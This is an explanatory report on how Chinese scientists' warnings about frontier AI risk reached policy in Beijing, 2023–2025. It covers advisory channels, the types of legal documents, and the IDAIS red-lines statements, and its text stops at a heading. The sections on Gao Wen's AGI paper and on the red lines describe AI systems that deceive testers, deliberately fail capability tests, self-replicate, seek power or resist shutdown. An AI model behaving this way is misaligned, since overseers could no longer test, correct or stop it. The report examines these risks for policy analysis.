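# Chinese scientists and government policy on frontier AI risk, 2023–2025

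## How scientific advice reaches policy in China

Frontier AI risk is the risk of very large harm from the most capable general-purpose AI systems, through misuse or loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down a system. From 2023, a small group of senior Chinese academics signed international statements warning of this risk. The group included Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar of technology policy. Several of the group also advised the Chinese state. This section covers whether policymakers in Beijing listened to them and continued to do so.

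This section compares Chinese scientists' influence on policy with that of Western scientists. Scientists worried about frontier AI risk had influence with the American and British governments in 2023, when both countries set up institutes to test advanced AI for dangers. By 2025 they had lost much of that influence, more sharply in the United States than in Britain, as political leaders turned to growth and to competition with China.

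Access means being heard by decision-makers, through a committee seat, a briefing, a lecture or a drafting role. Influence means a policy change that would not have happened, or would have happened differently, without the adviser. Influence seldom leaves the public evidence that access often does, and Chinese officials do most of their arguing in private. Much of what outsiders know about how China makes its AI rules comes from the work of Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. Even he describes parts of his map of the bureaucracy as informed speculation in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide he wrote after the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026.

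### Who makes the policy

China has two interlocking hierarchies, the Communist Party and the state, and the party is the stronger. The Politburo, some two dozen leaders under General Secretary Xi Jinping, sits at the top of the party. The State Council, roughly a cabinet, runs the government. It issued the national AI development plan of 2017 and the "AI+" plan of 2025, which promotes the use of AI across the economy. Neither body usually writes detailed rules. Sheehan notes that almost all of China's AI regulations have come from one level down, where ministries and agencies of similar rank write them with direction and approval from above.

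The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator of the internet, data and AI, has written most of the binding rules. Its main job is controlling online content. It doubles as the office of a party commission that Xi used to chair and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs, so it has a short reporting line to the top leadership. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology co-signs the CAC's rules and does much of the technical work behind them, largely through its think tank and testing body, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). The Ministry of Science and Technology probably led the drafting of the 2017 plan, and its expert committees produced the first official principles on AI ethics. Since a reorganisation in 2023, it has mainly advised the party leadership on science and has been less involved in domestic regulation. The Ministry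 of Foreign Affairs handles AI diplomacy, which its arms control department coordinates.

The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, also matters, but its role is less clear. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the leadership apparently asked the commission to coordinate AI policy across the ministries. The government never announced this, and Sheehan cannot say how the coordination works or how well.

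Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, describes the process as a "policy funnel" with four layers. The first is real-world events, such as the arrival of chatbots. In the second, Xi's priorities and party ideology determine whether an event counts as a problem, and of what kind. In the third, the "world of ideas", scholars, journalists, think tanks and companies argue over solutions. In the fourth, the bureaucracies turn some of those ideas into regulatory text. Proposals move back and forth between the layers. Xi has mostly set a direction. In 2018 he demanded that AI be "safe [or secure], reliable, and controllable" and left the details to others. Sheehan found no sign that Xi had managed the early AI rules himself.

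In the cases Sheehan traced, the CAC brought an issue before the party's Central Committee, wrote a draft with the help of experts from other ministries' think tanks, and then collected co-signatures. The CAC alone issued the draft of its rules on recommendation algorithms in August 2021, and three more agencies co-signed the final version in December. All of these cases concern online content, the CAC's established area, and in 2023 Sheehan doubted that it would keep the lead once regulation moved on to frontier research.

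### Where scholars get in

Scientific advice reaches policy most visibly through expert committees. The one that Xue Lan chaired for the Ministry of Science and Technology issued eight principles for AI in 2019 and a set of ethical norms in 2021, including that AI should always remain under human control. Academics wrote these documents. But Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, classes the 2021 norms as soft law from a single ministry, which did not necessarily represent the party leadership's views.

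Politburo study sessions bring scholars closer to China's leaders, though only for an hour or so. The leaders gather for an expert's lecture, and Xi gives a speech. They have held two such sessions on AI, in 2018 with Gao Wen of Peking University as lecturer and in April 2025 with Zheng Nanning, a specialist in computer vision. Paul Triolo, a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2025 session, points out that experts use the sessions to inform the leaders, and Xi uses them to tell the bureaucracy what he wants. The leaders also choose the lecturer. Helen Toner, in the same collection, took the choice of Zheng, whose field lies outside the current boom, as a sign that the newest developments did not especially interest the Politburo. That may read too much into one invitation. A lecture shows that a scholar had access to the leaders but very little else, because the public record consists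 mainly of Xi's remarks.

Drafting and standards groups are less prominent but bring scholars closer to the text of the rules. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, works under the CAC's guidance and writes the technical documents that companies consult when they prepare a model for approval. It recently set up a working group on AI safety/security, which Sheehan expects to play a key role in how the party-state understands frontier risk. The group's chairman, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, is Zhou Bowen, the director of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, and it first met in March 2026. Zhou is hardly an outside adviser, since he, like several of the scientists who have warned of catastrophe, runs an institution that depends on the state.

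Scholars have also drafted AI legislation themselves. In June 2023 the State Council announced that it would prepare a national AI law, and two teams soon published their own versions, one from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and one under Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing. Kwan Yee Ng reported in *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk for the Beijing AI safety social enterprise Concordia AI, that both drafts had provisions relevant to frontier safety and special requirements for systems above a certain size. She also reported that a senior official of the National People's Congress, the legislature, had suggested applying existing rules flexibly and running local trials before any national law. An updated expert draft in 2025 added protection for whistleblowers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. Expert drafts were still in the headlines of *AI Safety in China*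 in October 2026.

Experts have a formal place in lawmaking. Article 39 of the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) requires a meeting where experts can give their views when a bill raises specialised questions and needs a feasibility assessment. The results go to the legislature's Standing Committee. This applies only once a bill is on the Standing Committee's agenda, so it does not cover an AI law that exists only in scholars' drafts.

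University think tanks advise earlier in the policy process. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance has produced studies of how other countries govern algorithms, with recommendations for China. Scholars also write internal memos (*neican*), short unpublished reports that reach officials through universities, academies and state media. A leader may answer one with a handwritten instruction. Influence is hardest to establish for this channel because the decisive document, if there was one, may never become public.

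Outsiders can sometimes trace how academic research influenced a regulation. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, shows how Chinese labour sociologists studied food-delivery riders whose routes and deadlines were set by an algorithm. A magazine article that built on their research went viral in 2020 and caused a public outcry. Within a year, regulators had added protections for such workers to the rules on recommendation algorithms. The research changed what the rules covered, since the party's original concern was online news and had nothing to do with delivery riders. But the scholars had public anger behind them, and the CAC was already writing a regulation to which it could add the protections.

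### Professors and executives

Company executives often dominate American debates on AI policy. According to Sheehan, Chinese business leaders are less eager and less able to shape public debate. Academics tend to fill the Chinese government's advisory bodies, and officials consult them as policy develops. A warning from an academic like Yao is therefore better placed to reach policymakers than it would be in Washington.

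Companies also influence the text of regulations, more quietly than scholars and sometimes with more success. While regulators were preparing rules on deepfakes, Tencent introduced the blander term "deep synthesis", and the CAC adopted it for the title of the regulation. The draft rules on generative AI of April 2023 would have required providers to ensure that training data and output were "true and accurate", which no chatbot developer could promise. Scholars and companies both objected, and the final version was much less restrictive.

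Academics also speak within political limits. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three prominent researchers, offers a useful rule for interpreting their statements: prudent people avoid contradicting party guidelines, and some repeat messages they have been told to spread, but experts have considerable room to say what they think where the top leadership has not settled its view. Most of the statements the essay draws on were in Chinese and for Chinese audiences, so they are hard to dismiss as a show for foreigners. These limits also make scientists' influence hard to judge. If a scientist issues a warning and a party document later uses similar words, the scientist may have persuaded someone, or may have sensed early what had become acceptable to say.

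### What each kind of document obliges anyone to do

Chinese texts on AI differ greatly in authority and in whom they bind, but English-language reports tend to call them all "policies" or "regulations".

| Document | Who issues it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Central Committee decision | The party's Central Committee | Party and state bodies, which must work towards it; it puts no direct duty on companies |
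| Law | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Everyone within its scope; only a law can define crimes and their punishments |
| Administrative regulation | The State Council | Everyone within its scope, subject to the laws |
| Departmental rule | The CAC and ministries | Companies and users in the agency's field |
| Voluntary standard | Bodies such as TC260 | No one by itself; it gains force when a regulator checks against it |
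| Expert report or draft law | Committees, think tanks, scholars | No one |

The middle of this ranking is formal law. China Justice Observer, a legal information site, gives the order as constitution, laws, State Council regulations, and then departmental rules and local legislation, which rank side by side. The top row, a Central Committee decision, is a political command outside that order. It comes first because Article 3 of the Legislation Law places all legislation under the party's leadership. Ng counts Central Committee plenum documents among the most authoritative signs of the leadership's thinking.

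A Chinese legal text's title does not reliably show its legal status. A text called "provisions" or "measures" may be a State Council regulation or a lower-ranking departmental rule, and the Library of Congress (2014) advises readers to check who issued it. It may also be a "normative document", a less formal type of official document whose issuance the Legislation Law of 2000 did not govern. Judged by who issued them, China's well-known AI "regulations" on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI are departmental rules.

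Yet those rules require more of developers than many higher-ranking laws and policy documents do. Developers must enter their algorithms in a government registry and assess their own systems. The Third Plenum Decision of July 2024, in which the Central Committee called for oversight of AI safety, placed no such duty on them. The legislature added a clause on AI when it revised the Cybersecurity Law in 2025, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found no new legal requirement in it.

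Even a low-ranking document that is formally voluntary can become compulsory in practice. The self-assessments for generative AI largely followed a technical document that TC260 issued in February 2024. In that document, TC260 suggested that providers watch for long-term risks such as deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons, but it set no concrete tests for them. TC260 then began turning the document into a national standard, which would carry more authority, but the first draft, from May 2024, did not specify those risks. Ng, who describes this sequence, points out that TC260 soon covered frontier risks extensively in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which is also non-binding.

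Expert reports are not binding, and they differ enough that an official who wanted to delay action could find support in them. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, one state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority for governance because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

### The trouble with *anquan*

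The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". When Xi used it in 2018, DigiChina, a Stanford University project, translated his phrase as "secure, reliable, and controllable"; contributors to its 2025 forum used "safe" in translating the same words. An English reader could easily mistake this difference in translation for a change of policy.

A company pledge of December 2024 shows how much the ambiguity can mislead. Seventeen Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, promised to safeguard AI *anquan*, translated in the English version as "AI safety and security". Scott Singer, also of the Carnegie Endowment, saw the pledge as a surprising agreement between Chinese and Western developers on safeguards against catastrophe. The China Media Project, a research group that analyses Chinese official language, compared it with standards the CAC released in 2025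 that use the same word. The standards list 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. One set of sample questions, sold as a supplement, treats democratisation in Taiwan as a threat to national unity. A model could pass most of such a test without being assessed for the risk of escaping human control.

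Ten of the seventeen signatories had helped with the standards, and the China Media Project infers that the standards probably show what the firms meant by their pledge. That inference goes a little far, because a company can work under a censorship standard and still worry about catastrophe, and the group itself grants that some of the 31 risks match international concerns. The warning about the word translated as "safety" or "security" still holds, and Chinese standards still have a political side. Human Rights in China (2026), an advocacy group, cites a July 2026 study that found political requirements increasingly embedded in technical standards for generative AI. Sheehan writes "safety/security" wherever the context leaves the meaning unclear. The meaning usually depends on whether the writer lists the word beside epidemics and industrial accidents or beside rumours and separatism.

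### A scale for measuring how far a warning travelled

The four steps below were devised for this report and come from none of the authors named above.

1. **Being heard.** Scientists who warn of frontier risk get access: a committee seat, a lecture to leaders, a place in a drafting group.
2. **Wording taken up.** Their concern appears in an official text in a recognisable form. "Human control over AI" would count. *Anquan* by itself would not.
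3. **Institutions created.** The state sets up or backs a body to work on the risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes one candidate, the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 as China's self-described counterpart to the Western safety institutes. Sheehan is unsure whether it has any power beyond that of its member organisations.
4. **Binding duties on developers.** A company must test for a frontier risk, report it or hold back a model, and a regulator can act if it does not.

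Chinese regulators can reach the fourth step quickly when they want to. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that in April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued rules on AI companions that forbid companies to offer minors a virtual partner or family member. Regulators could also use an existing process to address frontier risk. Developers already file self-assessments with the algorithm registry, and Ng suggests that regulators could add a question about biological weapons.

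A warning may skip a step or stop at one, and the scale measures only how far it got. A phrase in a party document counts as step two even if officials would have written it without the warning. Crediting a scientist with the phrase requires further evidence, such as a draft that changed after the scientist saw it, or a clause, like the one on delivery riders, that regulators would not have written out of their own concerns.

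## From early warnings to the Bletchley summit, 2018–2023

Gao Wen, the Peking University computer scientist who lectured the Politburo on AI in October 2018, had access to China's leaders well before he published a warning about catastrophe. He also sat on a strategic advisory committee that the government formed that year to carry out its national AI plan. The official report of the session, which appears in English as DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), covers his lecture in one sentence and does not mention whether he raised any risks. Nearly all of Xi's speech concerns growth, industrial upgrading and keeping core technologies in China's own hands. Only one sentence is about preventing "potential risks", and it ends with his demand for controllable AI. Sheehan thinks that leaders who used this phrase meant national security and sovereign control over the technology, not the technical safety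 of the systems.

Like Gao, Tan Tieniu, a specialist in computer vision, addressed senior officials that year. He gave the legislature's Standing Committee a lecture on AI's development and social impact, which DigiChina translated as *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (2018).

### Gao's paper on artificial general intelligence

Gao's warning appeared in 2021 in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a state academy that advises the government. In *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) examined what could go wrong with artificial general intelligence (AGI). They defined AGI as a set of systems able to handle many kinds of intelligent behaviour, whereas narrow AI needs a separate system for each. Gao is the last of the seven authors, a position usually held by a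 senior researcher. The academy funded the work through a consulting project on AI safety/security and self-reliance, so the authors were writing as advisers rather than outside critics.

Their argument starts with a machine that people have built and can control. People write the algorithms until the machine becomes able to design AI by itself. Computers then replace them in the research, and because a machine may revise its own rules of development much more efficiently than people can, each round of improvement speeds up the next. They expected this process to take the machine's abilities far beyond human understanding.

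The authors give two reasons why fast progress, which would not be a catastrophe in itself, could lead to one. First, people could no longer vouch for the algorithms, because a machine would have written them, and even present-day AI is a "black box" to its users. Second, testers could not infer from a system's early good behaviour how it would behave later. People can control a weak system, but one that surpasses them in every ability and has become conscious may stop obeying, a reversal that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had named the "treacherous turn". Such a system could also choose its conduct to suit its situation. The authors conclude that if an intelligence explosion comes, "the default result will inevitably be catastrophic".

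They used "default" to mean the outcome if nobody takes precautions. They wanted a "controlled intelligence explosion", with people setting the starting conditions, rather than a halt to research. They gave no date for AGI and acknowledged that some scientists thought it was decades away.

The weakest part of the paper's argument is its claim that consciousness is what makes a machine uncontrollable. Most Western arguments about loss of control do not depend on consciousness, because a system without it could still resist shutdown if being switched off would keep it from finishing its task. The paper's remedies are also uneven. It points out that nobody could write explicit rules for every situation, and that a machine told to make people smile might do it by stimulating their facial muscles. It proposes monitoring a system's actions and interrupting it when it departs from human values.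 But it also recommends research to help AGI "learn to learn" and develop a human-like consciousness, while concluding that AGI should serve people passively and not learn on its own initiative. It is hard to see how a developer could follow both recommendations.

Sheehan notes that the argument was not new and that the paper matters because of Gao's standing. It is also evidence of how few others shared his concern, since the authors complained that Chinese academia and industry were paying attention to the development of AI and much less to the safety of AGI. In the same issue of the journal, Liu, Yang and Gao (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Supervision in China*, proposed measures a ministry could act on more easily: regulation that widens in stages as the technology advances, several levels of ethics oversight bodies, and enough room for public discussion of AI safety.

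### The human-control clause

In September 2021, less than four months after Gao's paper went online, the science ministry's expert committee under Xue Lan published its *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*. Article 3 contains the sentence that later readers picked out, "Ensure that AI is always under human control". In the English version from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University (*Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released*, 2021), the sentence follows a list of people's rights to accept or refuse an AI service, withdraw from an interaction at any time, and stop a system's operation at any time. In that context, it might mean little more than that users can switch a system off.

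Other articles in the full Chinese text, published in *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (China's Ministry of Science and Technology, 2021), come closer to safety engineering. An article on early warning states that those who manage AI should systematically monitor and assess its risks. Another states that suppliers should prepare emergency measures, guard against systemic failures and be ready to help others intervene in a system. The text does not mention AGI or self-improving machines.

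The committee did include people who thought about such machines. Its seven members in 2019, according to New America's *Translation* (2019), included Zeng Yi, who studies brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Huang Tiejun of Peking University, who co-wrote the AGI paper with Gao. If Huang was still a member in September 2021, he belonged to the committee when it issued the human-control clause, three months after the paper made its catastrophe argument. The overlap is suggestive, but no public record shows who proposed the clause. The committee's interest in the subject predates the paper, since its 2019 principles called for research on "potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI".

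Xue himself gave a more ordinary reason for the norms, one that even an official who cared only about growth could have accepted. In *薛澜*, an interview from Schwarzman College, the Tsinghua college where he was dean, he said that small problems can pile up if people ignore them, until the whole of society opposes a technology and its development stalls. He wanted to give companies clear rules and government departments a guide. He described innovation and governance as two wheels that move AI forward together.

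CSET's translators point out that the norms contain no means of enforcement or penalties. The norms were still more specific than what came before. Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at the German China think tank Merics, told the South China Morning Post that the government had previously issued only high-level principles on AI ethics.

### What the binding rules covered

Over the next year or so, the CAC issued rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes that placed legal duties on companies. Both sets of rules required "safety/security" assessments, which Sheehan finds were meant to stop services from spreading politically sensitive content or infringing on people's economic and social rights. Gao's concerns were different, despite the similar wording, and an assessor following these rules had no reason to check whether a system might deceive its testers or resist being switched off.

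The rules on generative AI kept this focus. The CAC published a draft in April 2023, about four months after ChatGPT appeared, and a final version in July. Between the two, regulators softened the demand for "true and accurate" output and removed a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced forbidden content. They also exempted companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China.

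The exemption made commercial sense and was reasonable for a regulation about public content. But it left out the stage that Gao and his co-authors feared most, when a system is still developing and possibly before any customer has used it. Under the 2023 measures, a laboratory could train such a system without filing anything, provided it kept the system from the public.

In their Concordia AI report *The State of AI Safety in China*, Zhou, Ng and Tse (2024) interpreted the relaxation as a sign that the government supported developing more capable models. They added that Chinese firms still faced compliance costs that companies in most other countries did not. Firms registered at least 117 generative AI products between August 2023 and the spring of 2024. The CAC was therefore inspecting models regularly, but mainly for the content they might generate.

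### The joint statements of 2023

After ChatGPT's release, Chinese scientists began to issue warnings together with foreign colleagues. Zeng Yi, among the earliest, signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in the training of giant AI models. In May he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which described the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Other signatories included Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu who headed an AI institute at Tsinghua, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement made the subject respectable because both company chief executives and their critics could sign it, but it proposed no policy, so signing it showed little about what someone wanted a government to do.

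In June the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading research institute, devoted a full day of its annual conference to frontier AI safety. Prominent Chinese computer scientists discussed the subject with Western colleagues. Concordia AI co-hosted the day. It is the source of much of what English-language readers know about this debate, and has taken part in these events as well as observed them.

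Andrew Yao, who had touched on AI safety in talks since about 2020, also began to speak about it more often and more urgently that year. His support counted for more than most people's. Sheehan calls him perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China. He spent thirty years at American universities before returning to China in 2004, and graduates of the "Yao Class", the highly selective programme he created at Tsinghua, have founded some of the country's leading AI companies.

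Zeng took his warning to the UN Security Council on 18 July 2023, telling it that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the short term and the long term. In the long term, he said, people had given a superintelligence no practical reason to protect them. The date comes from China's UN mission, which gives it for its ambassador's remarks at the same meeting. Accounts of the date differ, possibly because the *Global Times*, a party newspaper, printed Zeng's text on the 19th. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes both Zeng and the ambassador. MIRI, an American group that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, compiled the quotations to show that China would cooperate, so its selection is one-sided.

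Britain held the council's presidency that month and had called the meeting, so Zeng's appearance is not evidence that anyone in Beijing was listening to him. The speech by China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, is a better guide to the government's position because diplomats do not improvise on such occasions. Zhang warned that AI could become a "runaway wild horse" and wanted humanity to keep the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments". He also called for AI to be tested and evaluated over its whole life cycle. Xi made his own statement about keeping control of machines three months later.

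In October 2023, Yao and Xue Lan co-authored a more specific warning with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress", later published in *Science* as "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", warned that unchecked development could end in large-scale loss of life and "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". It called for a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety.

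That figure was far above any under discussion in China, where the idea of a minimum had hardly come up before. Zhou, Ng and Tse found several prominent supporters of a minimum, who named figures from 10 to 20 per cent. The financial technology company Ant Group claimed that nearly 20 per cent of the technical staff on its large-model team worked on ethics, but the three could not verify this. An expert draft of the AI law suggested tax credits for safety work, which would let each company decide the amount.

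The same demand for a third appears in the first statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first one with Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, in October at Ditchley Park near Oxford. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), from Russell's research centre, gives the text in both languages. The signatories believed that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", and they asked governments for a good deal:

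- compulsory registration of models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies
- independent audits of the developers of frontier models, and monitoring of large data centres
- "red lines" that, if a system crosses them, require its immediate shutdown along with every copy
- proof from developers, during training and again before release, that their most advanced systems will not cross those lines

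Chinese law required nothing close to this. The CAC's registry covered services based on their influence on the public, not the capability of their models, and the July measures had just exempted the training stage. The statement is also slightly firmer in Chinese than in English. In English, developers "should demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction" that a system is within the lines, while in Chinese they must prove it to obtain the regulators' approval. Scientists who wanted to flatter foreign hosts and keep quiet at home would have made the English version firmer.

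Four prominent Chinese scientists signed the statement: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and Zhang Hongjiang, the chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Both Zhangs also supported the lower spending figures, so they may have regarded a third as a starting point for negotiation. Gao Wen and Xue Lan, the scientists with the clearest formal channels to the leadership, did not sign. *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), by FAR.AI, the American non-profit that organised the meeting, states that one of its purposes is to "inform intergovernmental processes". The statement came out days before the British government's AI summit.

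### Xi's initiative and the Bletchley signature

Xi announced his Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, before the scientists had published either of their October texts, so its wording can't have come from either. The initiative is a short list of principles for international governance, one of which is to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Sheehan points out that this repeats the 2021 norms almost word for word, and that the top leadership had now endorsed a phrase from one ministry's committee.

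In the initiative, Xi also supported discussions on an international institution to govern AI within the United Nations, where China has a veto in the Security Council and many supporters in the General Assembly. The text opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI, and it came a day after the American government tightened its controls on exporting advanced chips to China. The initiative does include a principle of human control, but it also serves as a complaint about American policy, and the principle put no duty on any Chinese developer.

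Two weeks later, China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology and former AI researcher, to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. His ministry had been behind the 2021 norms. In the opening session he stressed human control over AI and a stronger voice for developing countries. China then signed the Bletchley Declaration with the United States, the European Union and 26 other countries. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm and promised to support research on frontier safety.

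Some observers took the signature as a sign of real concern. Zhou, Ng and Tse counted it among the evidence that the major powers' views on AI safety were converging. Wu's remarks fit that reading, since he repeated a principle that China had already adopted at home two years earlier.

Sheehan is more cautious. The declaration imposed no new requirements, and Chinese officials had often said they feared being excluded from international rule-making on AI. Signing let them stay involved whether or not they shared the worry about catastrophe. Their fear had some basis, since on the summit's second day a smaller group of governments, including Britain and the United States, agreed with leading companies on testing models before release, without China.

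The signature does not show which reading is right, because a government with either motive, or both, would have signed. Chinese institutions' publications for domestic readers are a better guide. In November and December 2023, Gao Wen wrote two articles for newspapers under the Central Party School and the party's Publicity Department, in which he raised the possibility that AGI could lead to the "extinction of humanity". Editors of such papers do not print views that the leadership has ruled out. Also in November, CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, published a paper on governing large models that mentioned catastrophic results from loss of control, though it gave more space to information security and false information. The concern was evidently not meant only for foreign audiences, but Zhou, Ng and Tse found no new binding regulation on frontier AI in the six months to May 2024.

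## The Beijing red lines of March 2024 and the scientists who signed

The Safe AI Forum held the second meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety at a Beijing hotel on 10 and 11 March 2024, with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence as its local partner. At the first meeting, near Oxford, the scientists had asked governments to define red lines but had not listed any. In Beijing they listed five and said the list was incomplete.

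IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warned of catastrophic or even existential risks "within our lifetimes", from both misuse and loss of control. Its signatories took as their model the cooperation between scientists and governments that helped avert a nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War.

### What the five lines would forbid

- Autonomous replication or improvement: no system should be able to copy or improve itself, or create a new system of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and assistance. A model that could move its own files to an outside server unprompted would cross this line. A laboratory could still use AI to help design its next model if people approved the work and took part in it.
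- Power seeking: no system should act to "unduly" increase its power and influence. An obvious case would be an agent that obtained money, passwords or computing capacity its task did not require. The signatories did not define "unduly".
- Weapons: no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions. Repeating a textbook would presumably be allowed, but guiding a novice through the design of a pathogen would not.
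- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out attacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. A program that only helps a human hacker would fall outside this line.
- Deception: no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other lines. A model that could deliberately fail a test of its hacking skills, time after time, would cross it.

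The other four red lines depend on the one against deception. A regulator would learn about a dangerous ability mainly by testing for it, and the tests would be worthless if the model could hide what it can do. Gao Wen had raised a similar problem in a 2021 paper.

The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid an ability, whereas the line on power seeking forbids only conduct. A developer could therefore cross the cyberattack line by building a model capable of a serious attack, even if nobody used it for one. This standard is strict, because a model that is good at finding weaknesses to repair them may be close to being able to exploit them. The signatories set no numerical limits, but they wanted researchers to turn the lines into usable tests before any system was at meaningful risk of crossing them.

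### How the signatories wanted to enforce them

The signatories asked governments to immediately start registering AI models and training runs above a certain level of computing power or capability. Registration would show governments what their most advanced developers were doing and give them a way to stop a dangerous model from spreading. In China, it would also have covered systems still in development, which the 2023 rules on generative AI did not cover.

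National regulators would then adopt requirements aligned across countries. International auditors would check whether each country's rules met the common standard, and the country's access to world markets would depend on the result. This was the most ambitious part of the plan and probably the hardest for Beijing to accept. Xi had objected in his October 2023 initiative to arrangements that obstruct other countries' AI development, and a failed audit could shut Chinese companies out of foreign markets. An American government was also unlikely to welcome the plan's audits.

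Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the red lines, for example through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. The signatories also repeated the Oxford demand that a third of research and development budgets go to safety.

### The second day

On 11 March the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), a press release from FAR.AI, the non-profit that then housed the Safe AI Forum.

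That account comes from the organisers, who had an interest in the meeting's success. IDAIS repeats the sentence on its website. Neither version gives any official's name, rank or ministry, or mentions any objection an official raised. Officials receiving three Turing Award winners might well have been enthusiastic out of politeness. The meeting is good evidence that the scientists had access to officials, but no official is known to have promised anything.

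### Who signed

The table covers signatories who worked in China. Their names come from the list that CHAI published with the Oxford statement and from IDAIS's website, which shows the statements each person signed. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) is the main source for the state roles. A dash means that the published profiles show no such role, though the person may have given advice privately.

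| Name | Post | State advisory role or office | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Dean at Tsinghua University and of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | – | Oxford, Beijing, Venice |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research | – | Oxford, Beijing, Venice |
| Zeng Yi | Professor, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Member of the national AI governance committee | Oxford, Beijing, Venice |
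| Zhang Hongjiang | Founding chairman, Beijing Academy of AI | – | Oxford, Beijing, Venice |
| Xue Lan | Dean of Schwarzman College, Tsinghua | Former chair of the same committee; outside adviser to the State Council | Beijing, Venice |
| Fu Ying | Head of a Tsinghua centre on international security | Former vice-minister of foreign affairs | Beijing, Venice |
| Wang Zhongyuan | Director, Beijing Academy of AI | – | Beijing, Venice |
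| Yang Yaodong | Assistant professor, Peking University | – | Beijing, Venice |
| Huang Tiejun | Chairman, Beijing Academy of AI | Member of the governance committee in 2019 | Beijing |
| Zhang Peng | Chief executive, Zhipu AI | – | Beijing |
| Li Hang | Head of research, ByteDance | – | Beijing |
| Tian Tian | Chief executive, RealAI | – | Beijing |
| Edward Tian | Chairman, China Broadband Capital | – | Beijing |
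| Tang Jie | Chief scientist, Zhipu AI; professor, Tsinghua | – | Venice |
| He Tianxing | Assistant professor, Tsinghua | – | Venice |
| Lu Chaochao | Research scientist, Shanghai AI Laboratory | – | Venice |
| Yang Chao | Research scientist, Shanghai AI Laboratory | – | Venice |

One copy of the Venice list omits Zhang Ya-Qin, probably by mistake. The organisers' website lists him as a signatory, and Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是"全球公共产品"* (2024), a notice from his own institute, names him as one of the initiators of the dialogues.

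Only four of the seventeen had a known state advisory role or had held government office. The Beijing statement had more signatories from business than the other two, including the head of Zhipu, a leading developer of large models. Zhipu signed an international safety pledge in Seoul two months later. Nobody from Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek signed any of the three statements. Gao Wen and Zhou Bowen did not sign any either, although two researchers from Zhou's Shanghai AI Laboratory signed in Venice.

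### Scientific standing and formal access

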